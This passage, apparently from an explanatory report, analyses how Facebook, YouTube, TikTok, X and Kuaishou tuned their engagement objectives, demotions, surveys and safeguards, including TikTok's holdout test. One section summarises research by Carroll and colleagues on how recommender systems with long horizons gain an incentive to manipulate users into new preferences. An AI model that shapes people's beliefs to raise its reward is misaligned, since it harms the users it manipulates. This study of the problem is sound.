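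In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with political parties in several European countries. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the 2018 change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Some parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policies towards positions that did better on the platform. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

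Politicians have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks, but the Polish estimate is also an admission of fault, and parties from very different political systems told much the same story. The main weakness of this evidence is that it has no comparison group. Spain, for example, was in the middle of a crisis over Catalan independence, which could also have made its politics more hostile. Constella Intelligence, a security firm, measured a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began in autumn 2017, before MSI existed.

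Facebook defended the change to its staff in October 2021, just before Haugen appeared on television. Its memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, repeated that research on well-being had driven the change. The company conceded that people were now more likely to see posts by a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views, but said "that's life". It added that hate speech had fallen to about 0.05% of content on the platform. That figure doesn't measure what the parties described, because a harsh attack on an opponent usually doesn't break rules against hate speech. The memo also repeated that Facebook's ranking could not explain society's divisions, but the parties had made a narrower claim about what they themselves now posted.

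### Why reshares carried so much of the harm

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares. In internal memos they wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares".

Each reshare takes a post further from the people who chose to follow its author. In a study that Social Media Today describes, 38% of views of link posts with misinformation came after two reshares, as did 65% of views of photos with misinformation. Only about 20% of the content from Facebook pages, the public profiles of publishers, businesses and politicians, reached viewers that way. Outside researchers who studied the 2020 election found a similar split. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, pages distributed the most content overall, but misinformation spread mainly from user to user, and roughly 1% of users accounted for most misinformation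 reshares.

These figures suggest a fairly precise correction. In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", those that reach a viewer who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. He argued that harmful posts often went viral before the company could catch them. A limit on deep reshares depends only on a post's position in the chain of reshares, so it works before any fact-checker has read the post and in languages that no classifier covers. It also reduces the spread of harmless posts, such as an appeal to find a missing child.

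### How downstream MSI worked

Facebook's data scientists later identified a part of the ranking system, which they called downstream MSI, that favoured posts likely to start long chains of reshares. It predicted how much engagement a post would gather after someone reshared it, and Facebook counted that prediction in favour of showing the post.

Suppose the system is choosing between two posts for a user called Ana. It first scores each post on Ana's own likely actions, as any ranking formula does. It then estimates how much other people would comment on and reshare the post if Ana passed it on. Finally it adds this forecast to the score. The following invented figures use the 2018 point values and leave out the closeness multipliers:

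| | Friend's holiday photo | Attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|
| Ana likes it (1 point) | 10% → 0.10 | 4% → 0.04 |
| Ana writes a significant comment (30 points) | 2% → 0.60 | 1% → 0.30 |
| Ana reshares it without text (5 points) | 0.1% → 0.005 | 2% → 0.10 |
| **Score from Ana's own actions** | **0.705** | **0.44** |
| Points expected from other people if she reshares | 20 | 40 |
| Downstream MSI (chance of a reshare × those points) | 0.02 | 0.80 |
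| **Total score** | **0.725** | **1.24** |

Ana is more likely to like and comment on the photo than the attack, so without downstream MSI she would see the photo first. Downstream MSI puts the attack first because it also counts what her friends and their friends would probably do with it if she passed it on.

Provocative posts gain from this in two ways. First, an accusation against a politician gives strangers a reason to reply and pass it on, while a holiday photo interests only people who know the traveller, so its chain of reshares soon ends. Second, the total number of reshares grows faster than the tendency to reshare. If each reshare leads directly to 0.5 more on average, a single reshare starts a chain of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 reshares in total. If each leads to 0.8 more, the total is 5, so a 60% increase in the tendency to reshare produces 2.5 times as many reshares.

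Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for posts on civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020. Hagey and Horwitz do not report the size of the effect. Cameron and colleagues list the launch note as *Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health*, so Facebook probably replaced downstream MSI with another signal. Facebook did not extend the change to all content, because Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of MSI.

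Restricting the correction to two topics made it depend on software that recognises those topics. If a classifier recognises 90% of the civic posts in one country and 30% in another, then 10% of civic posts keep their downstream bonus in the first country and 70% in the second. Facebook staff knew that the civic classifier missed many posts in countries at risk of violence. Backstrom, the head of ranking, defended the company's approach in general terms, telling Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had an integrity team to track these down and reduce them.

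### The angry reaction falls from five points to zero

Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" to its like button in 2016. Shortly before MSI launched, an employee asked colleagues whether counting these reactions five times as much as likes would fill the feed with controversy. The employee compared a dull post about buying a coffee, which might get a few likes, with an invented headline about political violence, which would get angry faces and therefore more distribution. Colleagues answered that this was possible, but that the company was working hard not to promote posts designed to attract engagement.

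Staff returned to the question in April 2019, when one of them began collecting evidence, thin at first, that political figures were using anger reactions as a weapon. By November a study had found that angry, haha and wow reactions were more common on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content than on other posts about politics and health. In December a researcher pointed out that Zuckerberg had told a user who wanted a "dislike" button to use the angry face, but an angry face then counted four times as much as a like. People who used it to object to a post were therefore making the feed more likely to show them similar posts.

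The weights changed in steps:

| Date | Angry | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 5 | 5 |
| December 2019 | 4 | 4 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| About 1 October 2020 | 0 | "love" and "care" 2; "haha", "wow" and "sad" 1 |

In early 2020, Facebook lowered the weight of every reaction by the same amount, although its researchers already had evidence that some were worse than others. An employee explained that people had made strong arguments on both sides, and that the company chose the cautious option because it was wary of judging the value of different emotions. But treating all emotions alike was also a judgement, and it suited some countries poorly. Metz cites an employee's warning that people in Myanmar take a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

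By July 2020 the ranking staff were ready to weight the reactions separately. They considered weights of zero and 0.5 for angry, and asked the communications department which would be "more externally defendable". They proposed zero on 31 July. On 15 September Facebook told employees that the new values would take effect around 1 October. The same set of changes removed deleted comments and single-character comments from the MSI count.

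The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook was unaffected. Some of the improvement may be due to the other changes in the package, but the result is still evidence that a platform can reduce some harm without reducing engagement. Facebook's spokeswoman described the change only in general terms, saying that the company continually updated the MSI formula in response to new research and user feedback.

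Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero left most of an angry post's score in place. On the 2018 scale, a hypothetical post with 100 angry reactions, 40 significant comments and 20 bare reshares would earn 500 + 1,200 + 100 = 1,800 points. With the angry reaction at zero and everything else unchanged, it would still earn 1,300, or 72% of the old total. People who react angrily often also write comments of at least five words, and those comments still add to the score.

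### The "big levers" experiment

Some Facebook staff wanted stronger corrections for countries where a false rumour could lead to killings. In an internal note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a team working on societal violence announced a month-long test of three changes. The team intended them for crises and chose the test countries from those that Facebook considered most at risk, leaving out the United States.

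The first change was a speed limit that slowed posts moving quickly down a chain of reshares. The second demoted any post that reached the viewer after two or more reshares. The third removed downstream MSI from the ranking of all content, which extended the existing civic and health change to posts the classifier had missed.

All three changes ignore what a post says. The team said it preferred such changes because fact-checkers and classifiers covered at-risk countries poorly, and because changing the mechanics of sharing caught more of the content that could lead to violence. The team also thought these changes were easier to defend than rulings on individual posts. Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, where staff judged that this had reduced inflammatory content. When a colleague objected that the evidence linking reshare depth to harm came only from the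 United States, a member of the team cited those demotions and analyses for India and Indonesia.

The experiment split 3% of users in the chosen countries across three test conditions and put another 1% in a control group. The team planned to compare the groups on inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential content", MSI and sessions. The note gives no results, and Facebook has not published any. Facebook staff had already credited the speed limit and the depth demotion with reducing both misinformation and inflammatory content, but they credited the narrower removal of downstream MSI with reducing only misinformation.

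The design would probably have understated the benefits, because reshare chains run through many people. If 1% of users see fewer deep reshares, the other 99% still pass them on at the usual rate. A launch to everybody would shorten every chain at several points. Suppose a change cuts each person's chance of passing a post on by 20%, so that each reshare leads to 0.64 more instead of 0.8. The average chain then shrinks by 44%, from 5 reshares to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.64), or about 2.8. The same arithmetic applies to costs, because a country-wide launch would also remove more comments and reshares than a small test would show.

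The team also hoped to learn which combination of changes worked best. With three test conditions for three changes, they could have tested each change separately or tried some combinations, but not both.

### Which changes were cheap

Of the changes Facebook is known to have made, the one to the angry reaction did the least harm to the business. It altered one small term, left alone the comments and reshares that the business relied on, and caused no measurable loss of activity. Facebook also took downstream MSI out of the ranking of civic and health posts, which the business could tolerate because most posts are about neither topic. Resistance began when staff proposed taking it out of the ranking of all posts.

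But the measured loss from a change also depends on where in the system the change is made. MSI was both the quantity that the feed maximised and a score by which Facebook judged its teams. When the company set the angry reaction's weight to zero, it did so in the score itself, so the angry reactions that disappeared could no longer count as a loss. Staff discussed whether the new values would make the score jump so much that teams' goals would need restating. Downstream MSI was a ranking signal that helped to raise the score. Removing it left the score's definition unchanged, so every comment that a shorter chain failed to produce counted as a loss. Two changes could therefore do equal good and equally little harm to users, yet one would register as a large loss and the other as none.

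Zuckerberg's condition concerned MSI, but a fall in MSI did not necessarily mean a fall in revenue or visits. The ranking team had concluded a year earlier that maximising MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions. An operator should check how a correction affects sessions, revenue and users' own ratings of their feeds, and count a lower engagement score against the correction only if one of those also falls.

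Cutting off reshares completely would clearly hurt Facebook's business, given the fall in clicks reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*. Slowing or demoting only deep reshares is a much smaller step, and the 20% figure for pages suggests publishers would keep most of their audience.

Facebook also had to consider political risks. Senior Republicans met its executives in June 2018 to complain about the feed. Brad Parscale, who had run digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover for reducing the spread of conservative posts. He had noticed his videos doing worse since mid-2017, months before MSI, so the new weights cannot have caused all of the decline he described. Accusations like his help explain why employees hesitated to rank emotions and why the violence team liked changes that did not depend on a post's content.

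Facebook could move quickly when the objective was driving users away. It found the problem on Indian Android phones in April 2018 and had a different mixture for 11 countries within about five months. The angry reaction's weight reached zero eleven months after the November 2019 study and nearly three years after an employee first asked about it.

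## Changing what the system predicts: from clicks to watch time to surveys

Facebook kept its engagement score and adjusted the weights. YouTube went further and replaced the quantity it was maximising. In 2012 it moved from clicks to watch time, the minutes people spend watching, and from about 2016 it gave more importance to viewers' own ratings. A new target changes the labels the system learns from and usually the metrics staff use to judge a launch, so it can reorder recommendations across the whole service at once.

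### Why YouTube gave up on clicks

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team was using machine learning to maximise clicks. The number of views was rising fast, but people were moving from video to video without finishing them. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) gives the example of someone looking for footage of a fight who clicks on a picture of a punch and finds a man in his living room talking about it. The system would count four successes if that person tried four such videos before giving up.

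In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose increasing watch time instead. He needed six months to win the argument, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog post that retells the story from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. The new ranking went live on 15 March 2012.

In 2012, YouTube told creators that it now favoured videos that increased viewing time both on the next view and on the views after it. By this measure, a three-minute clip that usually leads to 20 more minutes of viewing would rank above a 15-minute documentary that usually leads to two more, because the totals are 23 and 17 minutes. Some creators had started making shorter videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, while others were making longer ones. YouTube warned that neither tactic would reliably work.

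### A fifth of the views disappear

Views fell by 20% immediately. Goodrow later told Business Insider, "Everybody was going to have a heart attack!" Creators called to say something had broken. One complained that he would have to go back to work, because he had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading.

With 20% fewer views, the average view has to be 25% longer for total watch time to stay the same (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). YouTube said watch time rose immediately but gave no figures, and press reports conflict. MediaPost's *As Views Plummet, YouTube Focuses on Engagement* (2012), a summary of an Ad Age report, reported that views were 28% below their December level but minutes watched were up 57%. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total watch time fell along with views. By its figures, the average view grew 17%,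 from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95 after the change. Combined with 28% fewer views, that would mean about 16% less total watch time than in the winter. The 57% rise may be a comparison with a year earlier, in which case both reports could be right.

YouTube's leaders could accept the loss of views because they didn't expect it to cost them money for long. The site had as many visitors as before, and people who watch for longer see more advertisements. Gamba and colleagues note that YouTube was then trying to make its advertising model work at scale.

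In autumn 2012 Salar Kamangar, then YouTube's chief executive, and his deputies set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level at the time. According to The Information, staff heard that this goal would matter more than any other measure, including revenue. YouTube (2017) announced that it had reached the goal in 2016, and said of the original decision that "it wasn't an easy call".

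A fall in views therefore no longer counted as a failure, much as angry reactions no longer counted towards MSI after Facebook set their weight to zero. YouTube's experience is good evidence that an operator can survive a 20% fall in its headline figure, but much weaker evidence that one would give up revenue to correct a harm, because YouTube expected to earn more. Most of the inside account also comes from Goodrow, who proposed the change.

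### Time that viewers regret

Watch time counts an hour someone regrets the same as an hour they are glad to have spent. Goodrow acknowledged this in a 2021 post for YouTube, describing how he stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking.

Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, report a more serious complaint from critics inside and outside the company, who thought watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in the blog post on Doerr's book, an employee in early 2018 grouped videos from the far-right "alt-right" movement into an imaginary category and found that its engagement was similar to that of music, sports and gaming. That shows how popular the videos were, but not whether recommendations had led people to them.

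YouTube says it changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judges from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and then to explain a high or low rating. It counts only time spent on videos that get four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

In the following invented example, each target ranks a different video first. Expected minutes are the chance of a click multiplied by the minutes watched after a click. Expected valued minutes are expected minutes multiplied by the chance of a high rating.

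| | Misleading thumbnail | Celebrity feud | Cooking lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 30% | 10% | 8% |
| Minutes watched after a click | 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| Chance of four or five stars | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Expected clicks | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Expected minutes | 0.15 | **1.20** | 0.64 |
| Expected valued minutes | 0.02 | 0.36 | **0.51** |

Large video services add several predictions into one score, as *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes, so they do not switch cleanly from one prediction to another. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) treats handling competing objectives as one of the main difficulties in building such a system. YouTube still uses clicks and watch time alongside its surveys. An operator can therefore announce that it ranks by satisfaction while giving the survey prediction a very small weight.

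Company goals raise the same difficulty. By 2019 YouTube had introduced two internal measures, one of all time spent on the site, including reading and writing comments, and one of "quality watch time". Both influenced search results, advertising and creators' pay, according to Bergen and Shaw's sources, yet the company had not settled how quality watch time worked.

### Predicting answers that nobody gave

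Hardly anyone fills in surveys, so an operator has to estimate what everyone else would have answered. It shows a question after a small sample of views and stores each answer with data about the viewer, the video and the viewer's behavior. It then trains a model to predict the answer from that data and runs the model on every candidate video, including for people who have never seen a survey. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data and uses them to check the predictions. It also varies the importance of a signal from person to person, so it gives little weight to shares from someone who shares even the videos they rate with one star.

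Survey answers are extremely scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. After someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, the app may ask whether they are satisfied with it, and they can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of people respond, so Kuaishou gets at most one answer per 10,000 views. Every view produces behavioural data, which would swamp the survey answers if the company simply mixed the two.

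To prevent this, Li and colleagues gave the survey answers their own small set of parameters. The parts of the model that predict behaviour and satisfaction can use each other's output, but errors in one prediction do not alter the parameters behind the other. They also adapted a method from language model training that uses pairs of videos in which one got a better survey answer. It penalises the behavioural model when it gives the better video a smaller lead in score than the satisfaction model does. Only the adjusted behavioural model ranks videos in the live feed.

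In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time also rose, by 0.6% and 0.5%, so the correction did not hurt Kuaishou's business in the short run. But one week is too short to show whether people later regretted the extra viewing.

Li and colleagues checked the survey against engagement and found that satisfied viewers engaged more than usual with the video they were asked about, and dissatisfied viewers less. This suggests that people answered sincerely. But the more closely the answers agree with engagement, the less useful they are for correcting a system that optimizes for it.

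Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarise were already using predictions of people's survey answers. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. If the model predicts that a post will score two standard deviations above the average, the actual answers for such posts will average only about 0.4 standard deviations above it. Such weak predictions are of little use for judging what one person will think of one post, but they can still improve the average post shown across billions of rankings. The same model could also predict well for cat videos and badly for politics, so some platforms thought they might need extra surveys on particular topics.

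### Who answers, and what the operator asks

People who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. Suppose 10,000 people see the question and half are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied and 1% of the dissatisfied respond, the operator gets 100 positive answers and 50 negative ones, and apparent satisfaction is 67%. Giving each negative answer twice the weight would restore the correct figure of 50%. But the operator doesn't know the opinions of people who didn't respond, so it has to guess the response rates from other things it knows about them.

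The people who watch a video are also a biased sample of raters. Becca Lewis, then a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw about Red Ice TV, a political channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five most recent videos had more than 30 likes for every dislike. Organised campaigns can also push ratings down, as when users angry about YouTube's policies disliked its review of 2018 in large numbers. Randomly placed surveys are harder to manipulate this way than like and dislike buttons, because the operator chooses whom to ask.

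The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Nearly everyone chooses four or five on a five-point scale, so YouTube once offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Facebook's question about whether a post was "worth your time" also set an easy standard to meet, but views of misinformation fell by 12% when Facebook used predicted answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020.

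Operators can exploit this sensitivity. Several have tried different wordings until they found questions whose answers matched their existing quality measures. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a company could use an innocuous question found this way to justify a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. The demotions may still have been right, but when a company chooses a question because the answers match its own measures, those answers are poor evidence that users asked for the demotions.

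The main uncertainty for the business is whether satisfied users come back more often. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but that others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this question. In Kuaishou's test, its seven-day retention measure rose by 0.04%, which is encouraging but short-term.

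Asking people about a whole service is less useful for choosing between rankings than asking narrower questions. Facebook found in 2018 that MSI had increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being after six months. One platform said it could reduce teenagers' experience of unwanted contact from strangers but could do little to raise their general well-being.

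### Longer horizons and changed viewers

An optimisation horizon is the length of time over which a system adds up the results of its choices. A system that maximises the next click has a much shorter horizon than one that maximises viewing over several months. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study how the horizon affects a system's incentive to change its users.

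In one clickbait example, a misleading item earns more now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks far enough ahead avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

But a longer horizon also gives a system time to gain from changing a user. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user called Bob who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points by showing him one, but doing so turns him into a believer who values each further one at 100 points. The system breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third. They prove a more general result for simple cases in which the user has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the original one. If the changed user yields a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged user could,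 changing the user becomes the best strategy once the horizon is long enough.

The same reasoning applies to habits. Suppose an operator can choose between three kinds of recommendation with the following invented effects on one person's viewing:

| Recommendations | Minutes per day | Total after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 30 on the first day, then 15 | **30** | 120 | 465 |
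| Videos the person values | 20 | 20 | **140** | 600 |
| Habit-forming series | 16 for a week, then 28 | 16 | 112 | **756** |

Clickbait scores highest when measured over one day, the videos the person values over a week, and the habit-forming series over a month. The totals are the same whether the person loves the series or is unable to stop watching it.

Carroll and colleagues focus mainly on systems that learn to maximise reward over many steps. A ranker that predicts each view separately does not optimise for forming habits. But if its operator tests many versions and launches whichever brings the most return visits after six months, the launched versions will still tend to be habit-forming.

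Surveys do not solve this problem, because people answer them after watching the recommendations. Once converted, Bob would give conspiracy videos five stars. Carroll and colleagues show that if a system judges everything by the user's final preferences, converting Bob can be optimal even when the system plans only one step ahead. If the system instead judges by his initial preferences, and he starts as a believer but later changes his mind, it would still try to bring him back. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice.

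YouTube acknowledged in its 2021 post that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but said it does not want to recommend them. For such subjects, it gives human raters' judgements priority over viewers' satisfaction. It also used raters' judgements for the demotions it began in 2019.

An operator can at least survey viewers more than once. Some platforms ask people about their last session when they next open the app, after the excitement of a video has worn off. If the same videos score well right after watching and badly the next day, the operator has found some of the regret that watch time doesn't measure. A viewer whose beliefs have changed will give the same high score both times, so this method cannot detect Bob's problem.

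### Scoring posts without asking the viewer

Quality ratings come from paid raters, models trained on the raters' judgements, or simple rules, such as one that marks down copied material. They don't rely on the viewer's opinion. Most platforms at the workshop gave these ratings substantial weight.

Ranking for quality can win back the activity it loses at first, though slowly. Facebook removed many of its quality terms for a random group of users, which mostly let through more clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After one month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the rank of tabloid-style videos in 2015, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. These results cover low-grade material that most people tire of, so they are weak evidence of what would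 happen if an operator marked down political posts that a loyal audience enjoys.

Complaints are another useful signal. Facebook built a model that used light negative feedback, such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post, to predict when someone would dislike a post. When the company used the model in ranking in 2022, survey scores for whether posts were "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%, even though people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But platforms have to limit the influence of such signals because groups of users report or hide posts to suppress them.

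An operator can also consider who engages, not just how many people do. In a 2020 study of comments, Facebook found that content with engagement from across the political spectrum tended to be of much higher quality than content that only one side engaged with. Ranking by this kind of agreement is called bridging. It partly addresses the problem of Red Ice TV, whose likes came from people who already agreed with it.

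People cannot rate everything by hand, and software used to be poor at judging meaning. In 2019 Reza Zadeh, whose company Matroid sells video-analysis software, told Bergen and Shaw that such software could find every video about the moon landing but had trouble detecting which ones questioned it. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop expected generative AI to make quality ratings cheaper and faster.

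Piccardi and colleagues showed that this was practical by using a language model to pick out the hostile political posts for their re-ranking of X. But neither their experiment nor the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray and colleagues ran, changed partisan feeling by more than about two points on a 100-point scale.

These effects are small, but Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes have typically moved broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Both teams worked from outside the platforms, without the platforms' data on users. An operator could apply the same kind of ranking to every user and every device. Writers might then adapt to it, an effect no browser extension can test. The operator would also bear any loss of revenue, which the researchers did not.

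### X's declared objective and its released code

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, has said that the service should maximise "unregretted" user time. The company released ranking code in 2023 and again in 2026, so outsiders can compare this aim with what the ranking formula counts.

In both years the formula mainly counted predicted engagement. In the 2026 code, the closest things to a measure of regret are the penalties for reports and "not interested" marks on a post. X has repeatedly raised the "not interested" penalty since August 2026, which fits Musk's stated aim.

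But few people press such buttons, and someone who regrets an evening of scrolling may have no complaint about any single post. A formula that counts regret only when a user flags a post will miss most of it. A more convincing sign would be a formula that includes a prediction trained on answers to a question such as "Are you glad you spent time on this?" and gives it enough weight to change the order of posts.

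The code doesn't show whether X pursues its declared aim in other ways. For example, X might survey users about regret when deciding which changes to launch, without changing the ranking formula. For others to check its claim, the company would have to publish the survey question, the answers over time, and how large a drop in engagement it would accept for better answers.

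## Keeping the objective and limiting what it can show

New weights or a new target can reorder every feed on a service. Operators more often keep the engagement target and restrict what the system can show. They filter out some items, lower the rank of others, space out similar ones, or prompt users to stop. The ranking team can then keep maximising watch time while a safety team works on the exceptions.

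### Where the limits sit and why they are cheap

| Limit | Where it usually acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Before scoring, among the candidates | Keeps an item out of the feed, though people may still find it by searching |
| Demotion | After scoring | Lowers an item's score, for instance by halving it |
| Diversity rule | After sorting | Moves an item down if too many similar ones are near it |
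| Usage limit | In the app, outside the ranking system | Interrupts the user after a set time |

None of these requires the operator to change the ranking weights or the metrics it uses to judge launches. The loss of activity is also small. Suppose a harmful kind of video accounts for 1% of viewing time. If the operator removed all of these videos and people watched nothing in their place, viewing would fall by 1%. But the ranking system replaces each one with the next-ranked video. If people watch the replacements for 90% as long, viewing falls by only 0.1%.

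A usage limit is different, because it acts on viewing time directly. It is cheap only if users can easily ignore it.

### YouTube's demotion of borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included fake cures for serious illnesses and claims that the Earth is flat. YouTube estimated that such videos made up less than 1% of what was on the site. The videos stayed up, people could still find them by searching, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

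YouTube identified the videos by first asking paid raters to judge a sample against published guidelines. Up to nine people rated each video, and doctors advised on medical claims. YouTube then trained a classifier on the ratings and used its predictions to decide which other videos to recommend less.

In December 2019 YouTube reported a 70% average fall in the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to. The figure leaves out viewing that began with a search, a subscription or a link from another site. It also depends on how well YouTube's classifier recognises borderline videos. Suppose people used to spend 100 hours watching these recommendations, and the classifier recognises the videos behind 80 of those hours. A 70% cut reduces the 80 hours to 24. Adding the 20 hours that the classifier missed gives 44, so the true fall would be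 56%.

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked the change from outside YouTube in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*. They collected about eight million recommendations shown with videos from more than a thousand popular news and information channels, and used their own classifier to identify conspiracy videos. Recommendations of these videos fell sharply in the spring of 2019 and then partly recovered. By early 2020 they were about 40% less common than when YouTube announced the change. Claims that the Earth is flat had almost vanished, but other conspiracy theories still appeared regularly.

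The 40% and 70% figures are compatible. Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations, whether or not anyone clicked on them, and YouTube counted viewing time. The researchers also used a broader definition and collected recommendations without logging in, so they could not see what YouTube showed to someone with a history of watching conspiracy videos.

In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) had automated accounts watch videos that promoted false claims, then videos that debunked them. Watching the debunking videos improved the recommendations, but the researchers found little reduction in misinformation since an earlier audit, despite YouTube's promises.

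One possible explanation is that a demotion has less effect on the people most interested in the material. Suppose YouTube halves the score of a flat-Earth video competing with a science video that scores 5. For a newcomer, the flat-Earth video's score drops from 6 to 3, so it now ranks below the science video. For someone who has watched dozens like it, the score drops from 20 to 10, and it still ranks first.

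Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) followed the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and found that YouTube rarely recommended extremist channels to people who didn't already subscribe to such channels. That fits with a successful demotion, but they had no data from before 2019 to compare it with. The audits together make it likely that YouTube reduced these recommendations for ordinary viewers. They can't confirm the 70%, because only YouTube knows which videos it demoted and how long people watched them.

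### Videos that do harm in volume

YouTube's raters judged videos one at a time. A video about a breakup or a lonely evening would pass any such review and may comfort the person watching, but several hundred in a row could do harm.

TikTok's staff knew how quickly such runs could form. One employee used a test account to follow accounts with names like "sadnotes". After 20 minutes the feed was full of negative videos, and the employee wrote that it had lowered their mood. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr of NPR report this in *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), using passages of a Kentucky lawsuit that the state had failed to black out properly. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal ran a test with an automated account that lingered on posts about depression. After about 36 minutes, 93% of what TikTok showed it was about sadness.

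In December 2021 TikTok said it was testing ways to interrupt runs of videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and loneliness, which could be "problematic if viewed in clusters". It calls the technique dispersion. A rule of this kind generally needs a classifier that gives each video a topic. The system sorts the videos by score, then goes down the list and postpones any video that would exceed the quota for its topic. If eight of a viewer's top ten videos are about sadness and the quota is one in five, the next ten videos include only two of the eight, and six lower-scoring videos replace the rest.

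The choice of topics matters as much as the quota. If the classifier treats breakups, loneliness and grief as three separate topics, each can take one place in five, so the recommender can show a viewer six sad videos out of ten without breaking the rule.

TikTok has not published how much dispersion reduced repetition. A 2023 internal review described users without it as "at risk for falling into bubbles", so its writers evidently thought it helped somewhat. But *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the European Commission made a preliminary finding in November 2026 that dispersion is ineffective.

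### The users TikTok held out

By early 2022 TikTok had given the safeguard to 90% of its American users. It kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, on the old version to measure the safeguard's effect. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed this on 4 August 2026 in an article that draws on the internal review, which is under court seal. The article was reposted in *The Headline Shook Me*.

The holdout included minors, one of whom was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York. TikTok's system selected his account at random on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide in February. TikTok reviewed the account in March 2023, after Businessweek contacted the company for an earlier article. The reviewers wrote that the company's protections against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

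TikTok had served the account 7,563 videos in his last two weeks, or about 540 a day. The reviewers found that almost 10% broke TikTok's rules on suicide and self-harm. Another 73% dealt with subjects such as mental health struggles, suicide awareness and breakups without breaking any rule. So even perfect enforcement would have removed roughly 750 videos and left about 5,500 on these themes.

These records show that TikTok had recognised a danger, built a protection against it, and withheld that protection from a boy whose feed then filled with the material it was meant to disperse. They cannot show whether dispersion would have changed what happened, because suicide rarely has a single cause and nobody outside TikTok knows how well the safeguard worked.

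TikTok told Businessweek that the test was a routine check of whether its safety changes worked as intended, and that it had since refined how it runs such tests. It also expressed sympathy for families who had suffered a loss. In May 2023 it had told Congress that it did not believe using the platform had caused anyone to take their own life. When Congress asked for every case in which an A/B test had harmed users, the company replied that its rules also applied during tests, and did not mention the holdout.

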